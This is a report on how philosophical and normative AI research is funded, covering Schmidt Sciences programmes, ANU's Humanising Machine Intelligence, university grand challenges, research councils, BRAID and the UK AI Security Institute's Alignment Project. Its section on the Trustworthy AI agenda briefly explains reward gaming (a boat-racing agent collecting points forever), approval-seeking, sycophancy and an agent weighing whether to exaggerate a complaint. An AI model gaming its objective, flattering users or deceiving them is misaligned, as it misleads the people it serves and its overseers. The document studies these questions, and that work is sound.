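
In December 2025 Schmidt Sciences (2025) gave US$11 million to up to 23 teams in archaeology, history, literature and other fields. These three are fairly typical:

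- Harvard University's *Research team awarded Schmidt Sciences grant for AI humanities project* reports US$600,000 for multilingual tools to search and compare historical documents from across Eurasia.
- Princeton University's *Meredith Martin, Two Former Council Scholars Awarded Grants from Schmidt Sciences* (2026) describes a machine-learning toolkit for finding hierarchical structure in data, built by a team that includes scholars of literature, linguistics and music.
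- Kenyon College's *Kenyon Receives Major Gift for AI Work that Advances the Humanities* describes a system to help small archives save materials that are falling apart.

None of these projects is about how an AI system ought to behave. The same seems to be true of the 11 short development projects that Schmidt Sciences announced in January 2026. Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and AI Virtual Institute Development Awards* (2026) describes them as ranging from archaeology and dance to colonial history. One team, led from the University of Chicago, will study the limits of generative AI, but as evidence about human storytelling.

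Wendy Schmidt has said that AI may shed light on "the peaks of philosophical thought", so philosophy is welcome as a subject of study. A historian of philosophy, for example, could apply for support to trace how Arabic commentaries on Aristotle reached Latin readers. The 2026 call excludes projects on ethics and those mainly about the history or critique of AI, although Schmidt Sciences calls these topics important and says later rounds may cover them.

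HAVI planned to make 15 to 25 awards in that second round, with decisions in the summer. On October 14, 2026, Schmidt Sciences announced US$10 million for "one of the world's largest AI and humanities research programs". This is probably HAVI's second round, though the announcement could also describe a single large grant to someone else. If it is the second round, the average award is between US$400,000 and US$667,000, and HAVI has committed at least US$21 million in under a year.

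### The Science of Trustworthy AI

This programme offers the largest grants of the three. Schmidt Sciences invited proposals by May 2026 for projects of one to three years, in two tiers, one of up to US$1 million and the other from US$1 million to US$5 million or more. It is most interested in the larger projects.

Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), compares developing advanced AI to alchemy because developers add data and computing power and hope that good properties emerge. Its three aims are to understand and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and remedies that hold up in new situations, and to oversee systems that are more capable than their overseers or that interact with each other.

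The agenda traces misalignment to two sources. In misspecification, the stated objective fails to capture what people intended, as when the boat-racing agent collected points forever. In underspecification, several possible goals fit the training data equally well and the system learns the wrong one. For example, if users approved of every helpful answer in training and no unhelpful ones, a model might have learned either to be helpful or to seek approval. Its trainers couldn't tell which until users approved of an unhelpful answer or disapproved of a helpful one.

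Both accounts use people's intentions as the standard. This suits engineers, but philosophers will want to ask whose intentions count and whether those intentions are good. They could pursue these issues under three of the agenda's questions.

The agenda includes the question of what it means "in decision-relevant terms" for a system to be misaligned. It already treats sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as misaligned behaviour, but a grieving user who asks a chatbot for comforting flattery and receives it gets what they intended. A philosopher could propose an account of when a user's wishes, longer-term interests or considered judgement should set the standard, and a computer scientist could measure how often models depart from each. A model might be well aligned by one standard and badly aligned by another.

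The agenda also covers how models can represent uncertainty about values and act well when the right values are unclear. Philosophers have proposed several competing rules for this. Suppose an agent seeking a refund thinks it 80% likely that exaggerating a complaint is ordinary haggling, worth +1, and 20% likely that it is fraud, worth −10, while plain honesty is worth 0. If the agent acts on the more probable view, it will exaggerate. If it weighs each view by its probability, exaggerating scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, which is below 0, so it will be honest. In a joint project, researchers could test which rule models follow and debate which they should follow. They would also have to address the old objection that rival moral views may share no common scale for scores like +1 and −10.

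Finally, the agenda calls for ways to preserve human agency instead of replacing it, and suggests measuring this by how much better a person does when working with an AI. This measure seems questionable, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion from a good diagnostic system will do better than before while deciding less. A philosopher could help design a measure that separates performance from control.

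The competition's rules make it harder to get funding for any of the three projects than the agenda might suggest. Schmidt Sciences wants teams with relevant technical expertise, and it lists vague methods (such as "we will explore...") among the common reasons for weak proposals. Applicants must also say what everyone would learn if the project failed, which is harder for conceptual analysis than for an experiment. Policy and AI governance are out of scope. A philosopher's best chance is probably to join as a co-investigator and use philosophical argument to decide what the experiment measures.

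The known awards are consistent with this. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan received US$300,000 in the 2025 round to study when language models reason towards a favoured conclusion, as people do. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Maksym Andriushchenko, a machine-learning researcher who also won an AI2050 fellowship in 2026. Schmidt Sciences was due to choose the winners of the 2026 call over the summer but has apparently not published a list.

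### How the awards compare in size

AI2050 has become more generous. In 2023 Schmidt Futures, which then ran the programme, set aside up to US$7 million for senior fellows, and Schmidt Sciences (2024) later added up to US$5.5 million for that year's early-career fellows. For the next cohort, Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised up to US$12 million. The averages below divide each announced total by the number of awards:

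| Round | Awards | Total (US$) | Average (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050 senior, 2023 | 7 | up to 7 million | 1,000,000 |
| AI2050 early-career, 2023 | 19 | up to 5.5 million | 289,000 |
| AI2050, all fellows, 2024 | 25 | up to 12 million | 480,000 |
| AI2050, all fellows, 2025 | 28 | over 18 million | 643,000 |
| HAVI, December 2025 | up to 23 | 11 million | 478,000 |

Part of the rise is because fellowships now last three years instead of two. The 2025 average also combines awards of very different sizes. If each senior fellow received US$1 million, as Danks did a year later, the early-career fellows got about US$520,000 each. HAVI's average award is close to that early-career figure, but each HAVI award has to support a team.

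The Science of Trustworthy AI program has no meaningful average grant size yet. Its larger tier starts at US$1 million, which seems to be the maximum for AI2050's senior fellowships, but the program's grants can also be quite small, as Caliskan's was.

A senior fellowship or a grant near the top of the smaller Trustworthy AI tier would cover the illustrative joint project from the first section (about US$718,000), but an early-career fellowship would not. Philosophers who need Schmidt Sciences to fund a project of this size therefore have to be either eminent enough for a senior nomination or technical enough for the safety programme.

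### Does the founder's stake in AI affect the agenda?

Eric Schmidt spent years at Google and still has ties to the industry. Since 2022 he has chaired the board of SandboxAQ, a company that works on AI and quantum technology. He also chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, which advises on how the United States can stay competitive as AI advances. Manyika, who compiled the list that guides AI2050's spending, reports to the chief executive of Google's parent company. At least one philosopher among the fellows, Kasirzadeh, works part-time for Google DeepMind, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*.

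The programmes themselves give some grounds for suspicion. AI2050 starts from a future in which AI has been a great success, and its first hard problem is to make AI more powerful, possibly up to artificial general intelligence. Eric Schmidt has called AI "underhyped". The 2026 calls for HAVI and the Science of Trustworthy AI both exclude research on policy and governance, where researchers are most likely to recommend limits on what companies may do.

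There is also good evidence on the other side. The hard problems include catastrophic risk, treaties on AI, and races in which developers neglect safety. Stuart Russell and Dan Hendrycks, who have both warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, have been fellows. The Trustworthy AI agenda states that current alignment techniques are insufficient. AI2050 has funded political scientists, and Danks's project will produce advice on governance, so the exclusions in the other two programmes may just reflect a preference for technical work.

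Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences as a donor to a safety research fund, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those companies' joint industry body now manages the fund. Jaan Tallinn, a donor known for worrying about extinction from AI, also gave to it, so Schmidt Sciences' gift could suggest priorities close to either the companies' or Tallinn's.

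Schmidt Sciences prominently featured Kasirzadeh's findings about AI scientist systems in its annual report. This is the closest thing to a test of whether it will tolerate criticism, but the systems were open-source, so the case doesn't show how it would treat a fellow whose work embarrassed Google.

The founder's outlook probably influences which questions get funded more than what fellows may say about them. The John Templeton Foundation asks whether people should speed up or slow down the development of AI, while AI2050 assumes that development went well and asks how. A philosopher who thinks nobody should build artificial general intelligence could still fit under the problem on competition between countries and companies, but would be arguing against the programme's premise. Because nominations are closed and there is no public record of who was passed over, it is hard to find out whether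 such philosophers are ever considered.

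## What happens when a university pays for the work itself?

Universities mostly expect philosophers to find outside money for expensive projects, but some also run grand-challenge schemes, in which interdisciplinary teams compete internally for a large award spread over several years. ANU set up Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) through such a scheme. Seth Lazar and other philosophers worked with computer scientists on the project before Lazar founded the MINT Lab. The funding came with few restrictions on what the team could study, but it lasted only a few years.

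### How a grand-challenge scheme works

The University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) began its scheme, Bridging Barriers, in 2016. The university asked its researchers for ideas and sorted these into themes, and working groups turned them into research plans over a long series of meetings. This produced three challenges: one on making Texas more resilient to climate change and rapid urban growth, one on family health, and one on AI, called Good Systems. According to UT Austin (2021), each gets US$10 million of the university's own money over eight to ten years, plus help with fundraising, outside partners and publicity.

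Other universities choose projects differently. A faculty committee at Vanderbilt University's College of Arts and Science picks new ones every two years, and ANU had its teams compete by pitching.

Universities run these schemes because they organise themselves by discipline, and many problems don't fit within one. Dan Jaffe, UT Austin's vice president of research, said that universities had done very well out of specialisation but "don't do quite so well" at problems that touch many fields (UT Austin, 2017). ANU's *Strategic Research Initiatives Governance Framework* (2023) adds that Australian research funding gives too little support to interdisciplinary work. One of its investment principles is to back excellent research that may at first struggle to find money elsewhere.

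Philosophy done with machine learning often fits poorly with review panels drawn from a single discipline. One HMI project, for example, analysed more than 100,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers mapped the kinds of dilemma and measured how far readers disagreed about them. A panel of philosophers might object that counting opinions doesn't show who was right, and computer scientists might find the methods not new enough. A university committee doesn't have to decide which discipline the project belongs to, but it does have to compare the project with everything else the university could fund, and in HMI's case that included solar power.

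### The 2018 contest

ANU launched its A$50 million scheme in 2017, according to Lab Online's *Award-winning wearable sensor technologies could transform personalised medicine* (2017). The first winning project combined wearable sensors with genomics. HMI was one of four teams competing for a single award in the second contest, according to Higher Education Whisperer's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), a blog post from the pitch night that September.

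HMI lost the award to a plan to capture solar and wind energy in north-west Australia and export it to Asia. ANU's *Renewable energy to future-proof global trade* lists that project's funding as A$10 million from 2019 to 2023. But ANU also gave development money to two runners-up, HMI and a project on social cohesion, and its colleges (groups of related schools) added substantial matching funds.

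At the project's launch, ANU promised HMI over A$1.5 million a year for at least three years. Lazar puts the total at A$5.5 million, which may or may not include the colleges' share. Even as a runner-up, HMI had enough annual funding to run about four of the first section's illustrative joint projects at once.

The team had ten chief investigators from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law. Three were philosophers: Lazar, Colin Klein and Katie Steele. Lazar, who led the project, was also head of ANU's School of Philosophy and had until then written mostly about the ethics of war and risk.

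### "Australian values"

ANU's vice-chancellor launched HMI in August 2019, and the university announced it as a project to design AI that promotes "Australian values". In the same announcement, Lazar said the team was not assuming what those values were, or that Australians shared a single set. Lazar argued that Australians disagree about morality and settle their disagreements through voting, public discussion and press scrutiny, and that the values in AI systems should be "democratically legitimate" in the same way.

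Taken literally, the slogan suggests finding out what Australians believe and building it in. On that reading, if 60% of them would let a welfare agency use facial recognition on benefit claimants, that is a strong reason to allow it. On Lazar's reading, it would also matter whether parliament had debated the policy and whether claimants could challenge it.

The slogan may have suited a national university explaining its spending to the public. ANU had dropped it by 2020, when it advertised HMI's doctoral places and wrote instead of "democratically, constitutionally, and culturally legitimate" systems. In the same advertisement, ANU sought students committed to "values that we all endorse", which is hard to reconcile with Lazar's point that Australians disagree.

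### What the team worked on

HMI had four research themes, each with normative questions of its own:

- **Governance.** When may governments and technology platforms use AI to exercise power, and what explanations do they owe the people affected?
- **Personalisation.** If platforms decide who gets attention online, how can they share it out fairly?
- **Algorithmic ethics.** How can engineers design moral considerations into systems that act without a human supervisor?
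- **Human-AI interaction.** Is there such a thing as moral skill, and do people lose it when they rely on machines?

The third theme shows best why the philosophers needed computer scientists. AI planning systems use sequential decision theory, which evaluates courses of action made up of many steps. According to the 2020 advertisement, moral philosophy had no equivalent. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone on each trip. Most people would accept that risk for one trip, but over 10,000 trips the chance of at least one injury is about 63%. A moral theory applied to one choice at a time could permit every trip without addressing whether making all of them is acceptable. To fix this, a philosopher has to say how risks add up morally, and somebody has to put the answer in a form that a planning system can use.

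Under this theme, the team also asked how to choose the values. It considered whether designers should aim at moral truth or give weight to moral disagreement, and whether machines should meet higher standards than people in the same position.

By the time of the advertisement, HMI had nine research fellows and three PhD students. Each student belonged to one discipline. A supervisor from that discipline chaired the student's panel, and at least one other member had to come from a different field. ANU referred applicants to its general scholarships, so the project seems to have offered supervision and colleagues more than stipends of its own.

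### What it produced

HMI's philosophers wrote about automated influence, face surveillance and the use of personal data to set insurance prices. Lazar and two HMI researchers, Claire Benn and Pamela Robinson, later helped edit a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on normative theory and AI. The project also changed some teaching. According to ANU, two HMI fellows together taught a computer science course on decisions under uncertainty and their moral implications. One of them, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later became an AI2050 fellow.

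The computer scientists studied how online items draw attention to each other, and built Smallset Timeline, a tool that shows the changes made to a dataset as a kind of cartoon strip. UT Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023) presents the tool as a way to record where a machine-learning system's data came from. Such a record would help someone check the system for unfairness, but building the tool is not itself normative research.

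HMI's clearest attempt to turn a normative standard into a measurement came from two lawyers. Bateman and Powles (2021), in *Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector*, derived six criteria from the basic requirements of liberal democracy, such as whether citizens can know how a system works and challenge it before an independent court. They gave the law governing each of four systems up to four points per criterion, or 24 in all:

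| System | Score out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia's automated recovery of welfare debts | 8 |
| COMPAS, a tool in American criminal sentencing | 4 |
| Sharing of British health records with Google DeepMind | 5 |
| Live facial recognition by British police | 11 |

All four scored zero for "assent", which requires specific legislation to authorise the use of AI. The totals give each criterion equal weight, so a reader who cares much more about court challenges than about legislation could reasonably rank the systems differently. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, funded the paper alongside ANU.

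### What survived

At A$1.5 million a year, the A$5.5 million would have run out in 2022 or 2023. By then Lazar had stepped down to take up a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council, and he had launched the MINT Lab in 2022. Lexing Xie, a computer scientist from the original team, replaced him as director. HMI still grew, from 22 people in 2020 to more than 40 academics, postdocs and PhD students in 2023.

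ANU's *Computing for Social Good Seed Grants 2023* (2023) describes a competition that HMI ran with the School of Computing, offering up to A$25,000 for a year. Applicants pitched their ideas over lunch, received written comments, and revised their proposals within five days. At 2026 rates, the maximum grant would pay a postdoctoral researcher for about ten weeks. The rules required every team to include a member of the School of Computing but did not require a philosopher.

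That December HMI held a workshop to celebrate its achievements and discuss its future. Higher Education Whisperer's *AI in Society* (2023) lists talks on data privacy, AI in art museums, everyday moral decisions and robots that work with people. The workshop is the top item on ANU's news page for HMI, and it is unclear how much the initiative has done since.

Some of the main benefits went to other universities. Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Past Academic Staff* records that Kasirzadeh moved to the University of Edinburgh in 2022 and then to Carnegie Mellon. Lazar has since moved too, though MINT Lab lists a continuing professorship at ANU. This is a good return on A$5.5 million for normative AI research as a field, but ANU might be less satisfied with having trained people for its competitors.

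### Good Systems and Vanderbilt

UT Austin and Vanderbilt have both made AI a grand challenge, with less room for philosophers. The comparison uses the exchange rate of 65 US cents assumed earlier:

| | HMI | Good Systems | Vanderbilt's AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| University money | A$5.5 million (US$3.6 million) | US$10 million | No sum given |
| Length | At least three years from 2019 | Eight to ten years from 2019 | No end date given |
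| Leaders | A philosopher, then a computer scientist | A professor of information as founding chair | Two historians |
| Philosophers | Three of ten chief investigators | Can join mixed teams | None among the five named organisers |

Good Systems is the larger scheme but has less money per researcher. In 2021 it had over 130 researchers and less than US$10,000 a year for each, while HMI had about US$44,000 for each of its 22 people in 2020. These figures don't show what individuals received, since many members already had university salaries. But HMI could afford to employ people to work together every week, whereas Good Systems mostly gives teams small grants. The latest are worth up to US$50,000 for one year, according to UT Austin's *iSchool Professors Smith, Huff, and Ding Awarded Good Systems Seed Grants* (2026), and are meant to help the teams win outside funding.

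Good Systems also starts from a different view of values. It aims for AI to follow "broadly accepted values", and its topics include disinformation, surveillance, racial justice and smart cities. If people already accept the values, most of the remaining work is building and testing systems, which an engineer can do. In its early calls, the programme did ask teams to define good systems as well as evaluate and build them, so a philosopher could have applied. But UT Austin's *Good Systems Awards Seed Grants to Six Faculty Teams Advancing Human-Centered AI* (2026) lists eight researchers as leading this year's six teams, three from engineering and only one from liberal arts.

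Vanderbilt University's project has the most philosophical agenda of the three and apparently the least money for research. Its *Key Questions* asks whether a machine could have legal standing, whether people should extend some basic rights to human-like machines, and how to think constructively about existential risk. Yet its *Grand Challenge Initiative* lists historians, computer scientists and a psychologist as the organisers. The project supports seminars, guest speakers, courses and joint grant-writing. These could help a philosopher find a computer scientist to work with, but the two would probably still need an outside grant to build anything.

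### Is university money better than a grant?

Researchers have more say over the question when a university funds the work itself. HMI could make governance one of its main themes, whereas Schmidt Sciences excludes governance from two of its 2026 calls. HMI's philosophers also did not have to fit their work to a founder's interests. But this freedom depends on the university's leaders. In 2019, ANU itself chose Indigenous health as the topic of its next grand challenge.

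University funding can also attract outside funding. HMI signed a research agreement with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that works on ethical machine learning. HMI's members then wrote about insurance pricing with industry experts before winning the later research-council grant on the same subject. Lillibridge reported in *$1 million investment allows for ethical AI research at UT* that Good Systems attracted US$1 million from the MITRE Corporation. It is hard to say how much of this money would have come without the university funding. Lazar, for example, had won two research-council grants before HMI existed.

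The biggest weakness of university funding is that it ends, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the research. ANU has run no grand-challenge contest since 2019 because of the financial effects of COVID. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln made 2025 the last year of its own competition, according to its *Request for Proposals*, and UT Austin's original timeline for Bridging Barriers ends in about 2027. An end date is particularly awkward for joint work because philosophers and computer scientists need time to learn each other's methods. A student who joined HMI in 2020 could easily have needed until 2024 to finish a doctorate, a year or two after the guaranteed funding ended.

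ANU's own review also found that the university had not set clear measures of success at the start of several initiatives, and that some had spent too little on explaining their results. ANU now suggests planning "off ramps" for initiatives it wants to wind down, such as turning an institute into a virtual network with less support.

The university's remedy could make life harder for philosophers. ANU's first principle for these investments is long-term "societal transformation" through traceable research impact. In an early draft of its expectations, ANU expects even teams doing fundamental research to be approaching possible partners, although they can also point to citations and invited talks. Bateman and Powles could meet this kind of test fairly easily by showing that an official had used their audit. Someone working out how a robot should add up small risks might wait decades for comparable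 evidence. ANU accepts that some research will fail and doesn't require every project to meet all seven of its principles, but a team hoping for renewal would still have good reason to write the policy paper first.

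## What do national research councils fund?

National research councils mostly let researchers choose the topic, and several have made large grants to philosophers who study AI. These grants usually fund projects on what AI systems are or what they can know, and less often projects on how the systems ought to behave. Governments also fund AI programmes with narrower aims. Britain has two. One places humanities scholars with outside organisations, and the other funds mostly technical work on keeping AI under human control.

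### How a council reaches a decision

The Australian Research Council (ARC) has two application stages for its Discovery Projects scheme. Applicants first submit a short expression of interest, which is meant to save researchers from writing full proposals that will probably fail. Research Professional News' *Australian Research Council introduced stage before full applications to reduce wasted effort* reports that the ARC received 4,147 expressions of interest for 2025 and invited 1,141 of the applicants (27.5%) to submit full proposals. Applicants got a letter ranking but no written feedback.

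Each expression of interest goes to one of five panels. For 2026, the humanities and creative arts panel received 365 of the 4,063 submissions (9%), while the engineering and computing panel received 1,120 (Australian Research Council, 2025). A team of philosophers and computer scientists could plausibly apply to either, but only the panel they choose discusses the application at the final meeting. Assessors from other panels have to rely on the lead assessor to pass on their views. For example, if the humanities panel considered a study of moral dilemmas on Reddit, the computer scientist who had assessed its methods might not be at the meeting to defend them.

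For each full application, the lead assessor recruits four specialists, who write comments and give scores. The applicant sees the comments, but not the names or scores, and has two weeks to reply. The lead assessor and a second generalist then finalize their own scores, software ranks the applications, and the committee discusses the ranking. The lead assessor also proposes a budget, which may be smaller than the applicant requested but not larger. Budget cuts are a bigger risk for joint work, because a laboratory that loses its engineer may be unable to run its experiments.

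The Australian Research Council (ARC) gives 45% of the marks for the quality and originality of the project, 30% for the investigators' record and abilities, 15% for benefit and 10% for feasibility. Applicants must also explain in a statement how the research serves the national interest. A senior officer of the university certifies the statement, and the ARC accepts that certification as final. The statement earns no marks, but assessors may take it into account, and the ARC's board sees it before the final decision. Research on AI seems able to meet this requirement easily. For example, a philosopher who studies AI agents could write that Australians will soon rely on them to shop, borrow and deal with the government.

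The Australian Research Council (2024) also lets applicants for Future Fellowships and early-career awards reply to the specialists' comments. Its Linkage Projects fund collaboration with partners outside universities, such as Seth Lazar's work on insurance.

### What philosophers of AI have won

These three awards give a sense of the range:

| Philosopher | Funder | Main question | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
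| Colin Klein, ANU | ARC (Discovery Projects) | When are a natural and an artificial intelligence equivalent? | A$435,598 |
| Matthieu Queloz, University of Bern | Swiss National Science Foundation | How far should people think of AI systems in cognitive terms? | CHF 1,619,334 |
| Mona Simion, University of Oxford | European Research Council (Advanced Grant) | Can an AI system know or understand anything? | €2.5 million |

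Klein, one of the original investigators on ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project, starts from the fact that computers often outperform people at a task while doing it differently. Suppose a student and a language model both pass a logic exam, the student by working through each step and the model by matching the questions to similar ones in its training data. Klein wants a framework for deciding whether they have the same ability. ANU College of Arts and Social Sciences' *CASS researchers awarded 2.75$ million in ARC Discovery Projects* also lists Klein as sharing in a second award, A$478,013 for a Macquarie University-led project on trust and fake news in social networks.

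Queloz argues that concepts such as belief and understanding are "indispensable, yet inadequate" for AI, according to Daily Nous' *Large Grant for Artificial Cognition Project* (2025). People need these concepts to decide when to trust a system, but the concepts come with assumptions about human beings. Queloz's project is an unusual normative project because it concerns how people ought to think about AI more than how AI ought to act.

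Simion's five-year project starts in April 2027. *Exeter College Fellow awarded prestigious ERC Advanced Grant for artificial intelligence research* (Exeter College, Oxford, 2026) describes the project as studying whether AI systems are only sophisticated tools or can be "epistemic agents", meaning agents that can know things, have reasons for what they believe, and be responsible for getting things wrong. Responsibility for errors is also an ethical question. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour, it matters whether the system itself can have been careless or only the people who built and used it. Simion will also study the principles that should govern trust between people and AI.

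Klein's grant would cover about 40% of the example joint project in the first section, and Simion's would cover at least three such projects. A Discovery grant is therefore usually enough to fund a philosopher and perhaps one postdoctoral researcher, while a European grant could fund a laboratory.

The European Research Council (ERC) has funded other philosophers of AI. Its *ERC Consolidator Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2025) includes Samuli Reijula of the University of Helsinki, for a project on automating scientific discovery, and Michael Stuart of the University of York, for one on scientific progress and AI. J. Adam Carter of the University of Glasgow won roughly €2.5 million in the previous round of Advanced Grants to study know-how and control "across intelligence domains", according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Among Recent Large ERC Grant Winners* (2025).

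Nearly all of this is epistemology, the study of knowledge, or philosophy of science. The ERC puts philosophy in the same panel as literature and the study of ancient texts. That panel made 27 awards across the 2025 Consolidator Grants and the Advanced Grants listed in the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2026). The three philosophical projects on AI, by Simion, Reijula and Stuart, all have titles about knowledge or science. The clearest normative title on AI comes from the panel for law and politics, which funded Brian Barry of Trinity College Dublin to develop a framework for "principled AI-assisted judicial decision-making". The ERC is evidently willing to fund ethics, since an earlier grant went to Mihaela Constantinescu for work on avatars and moral responsibility, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Awarded ERC Starting Grants*.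 Moral philosophers who study AI may apply less often, or they may apply and be rejected, but the ERC's lists of winners don't show which.

In Australia, Raphaël Millière, who was also an AI2050 fellow, won an early-career award at Macquarie to connect the low-level mechanisms of AI systems with their behaviour. The project is expected to produce a monograph and new interpretability methods (ways to study a model's internal workings), and to help with "critical safety issues", according to the summary on CivicGraph's *Philosophical Foundations of Mechanistic Understanding in AI* (2026). A technical safety funder might well have supported the same project.

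### Does peer review favour safe topics?

A common complaint about peer review is that it rewards solid projects over adventurous ones. The ARC's weights show how this could happen. The marks below are invented, and the ARC's assessors actually use letters from A to E, but the weights are real:

| Criterion | Weight | Adventurous project | Safe project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and innovation | 45% | 90 | 75 |
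| Investigators | 30% | 85 | 85 |
| Benefit | 15% | 60 | 80 |
| Feasibility | 10% | 50 | 95 |
| **Weighted total** | | **80.0** | **80.75** |

The safe project scores slightly higher overall, despite scoring 15 marks lower on the most heavily weighted criterion. Small differences like this matter when most applications fail. The ARC funded 16.3% of 2,590 applications in the 2024 round, the last before it introduced expressions of interest.

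The ARC's procedure may add to the problem. An adventurous project is likely to divide its assessors. Staff flag applications with very different scores, but the committee doesn't discuss them unless a member asks. An applicant whose unfamiliar method puts off the first-stage panel can't respond, because the ARC allows replies only on full applications. The odds are much better at the second stage. The ANU College of Arts and Social Sciences gives an average success rate of 48.8% for Australia's leading research universities in the 2026 round, presumably counting only full applications.

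The awards themselves don't look especially timid, though. Whether a machine can know anything is contentious, and a reviewer who thinks it obviously can't could have dismissed Simion's project as confused. The ERC intends its Advanced Grants for ambitious, high-risk work by established researchers. The ARC includes novelty in its most heavily weighted criterion and tells assessors to give a D to work that is sound but "lacks a compelling element".

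The evidence that the councils are cautious about whom they fund is somewhat stronger. Simion was already leading another ERC project, and Klein won a share of two Discovery grants in the same round. They may have won because they are very good, but 30% of the ARC's marks depend on the investigators, and a philosopher who wants to start working with computer scientists has no record of doing so. The ARC tells assessors to judge applicants' records against the opportunities they have had, which should help younger applicants more than a professor who is changing fields.

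### When governments overrule the reviewers

For years, an Australian minister could reject a grant after the Australian Research Council's reviewers had recommended it. Times Higher Education's *Australian Research Council reforms pass parliament* reports that four Liberal Party ministers vetoed 32 such grants, mostly in the humanities, over almost two decades. One of them, Simon Birmingham, blocked 11 humanities projects worth A$4.2 million without announcing it. Daily Nous' *Political Interference in Humanities Grants in Australia* quotes the Australasian Association of Philosophy, which called the vetoes "arbitrary and unjust".

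The direct effect of ministers rejecting grants was small. The ARC made about 420 Discovery grants in 2024, and a humanities scholar was far more likely to miss out because other applicants ranked higher than because a minister intervened. The indirect effect could have been larger, because researchers could not predict which titles a minister would dislike, and some may have chosen blander ones.

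Parliament changed the law in March 2024, after a review by Margaret Sheil, a former head of the ARC. Since July 2024 a board has made the final decision on most grants. Ministers still approve the funding guidelines, decide on some large programmes such as the ARC's Centres of Excellence, and can block a grant for reasons of security, defence or international relations (InnovationAus, *Govt research vetoes stamped out*). The education minister, Jason Clare, approved the current guidelines in August 2025, and they still include the national interest statement (Australian Research Council, 2025).

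Clare has since used the security power to stop 13 grants at once, about 40% of the earlier total. They included six that the board had intended to fund under Discovery Projects, according to Times Higher Education's *Labor minister vetos research grants on national security grounds*. Future Campus' *Clare Vetoes 13 ARC Grants* notes that the minister must tell Parliament about each use of the power, so vetoes can no longer stay secret, but the ARC gave no details of the projects. Any of them could have been about AI. A security veto should rarely affect a philosopher working alone, but it might be more likely for a joint project with computer scientists who have foreign funding or affiliations, which applicants must declare.

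The American government went much further in April 2025, when the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) terminated more than 1,400 grants. The NEH had been supporting humanities research on AI since 2023. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, helped choose which grants to terminate. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, by the law firm Feldesman, reports that they used AI tools to flag projects as related to diversity, equity and inclusion because of words such as "history", "culture" and "identity". A philosopher writing about culture and AI could have lost a grant this way, though it is unclear how many of the terminated projects concerned AI.

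On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful and violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that she permanently barred the government from enforcing them. By the end of June, 14 months after the terminations, the NEH was offering to reinstate the grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). A scholar on sabbatical can resume a book after such a gap, but a team would probably have lost its postdoctoral researchers.

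The National Science Foundation, which has funded research on fairness in AI, also terminated grants in spring 2025, including some on misinformation and diversity. The NEH ruling doesn't cover those terminations.

### BRAID and the push for responsible AI

Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council launched Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) in 2022, with £15.9 million to spend by 2028. The University of Edinburgh leads it, in partnership with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. One of BRAID's two directors, Shannon Vallor, is a philosopher, and Design Informatics lists moral philosophy among the team's areas of expertise.

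BRAID's fellowships place 17 humanities scholars with outside partner organisations, according to Edinburgh Innovations. The fellows share £2.4 million, an average of about £141,000 each. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* lists data ethics, copyright law and digital design among their fields. A fellow can see how an organisation makes decisions about AI, which is hard to learn from a philosophy department.

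The larger awards are for "demonstrators", which try out responsible AI in a particular setting. *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors*, published by the council's parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), reports £3.5 million for three demonstrators, on live music, the arts, and the environmental governance of AI. The average award of almost £1.2 million could easily pay for philosophers and engineers to work together. But UKRI's *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators* required applicants to design their projects with partners outside universities, so a philosopher had to find an organisation interested in the question.

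BRAID is good evidence that governments steer research towards trust and adoption. UKRI wants responsible AI that "the public can trust" and "businesses will adopt". The first aim leaves plenty of room for philosophy, because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and someone has to say what would make trust reasonable. The adoption aim is more restrictive. Suppose a fellow placed with a hospital concludes that it should not use AI to decide which patients to see first, however accurate the system is. That could be excellent research, but it would not help anyone adopt AI, and the hospital might be reluctant to host another fellow.

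Government departments have had even more influence over a related scheme, the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships*. They helped design the scope of each policy-led fellowship so that the research would fit their priorities. The topics include building trust in AI through regulation and enhancing national security. A fellow could still criticise a department's policy, but the department had already chosen which policy the fellow would discuss.

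The claim is much less true of the councils' open competitions. The ERC judges proposals on excellence alone and has no national interest test. In Australia, Klein's project summary mentions public understanding of AI, but the question of when two intelligences are equivalent has little to do with any government priority. Australian philosophers can also win grants without working on AI. Katie Steele, another of the original investigators on ANU's AI project, won A$333,294 in the 2026 round for research on ethics, sustainability and future generations.

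### The AI Security Institute's alignment grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on how to stop AI systems from acting against people's intentions. The project is partly publicly funded but has the aims of a safety funder. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and several safety philanthropies have also contributed, so the companies whose systems most need this research are paying for some of it. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria.

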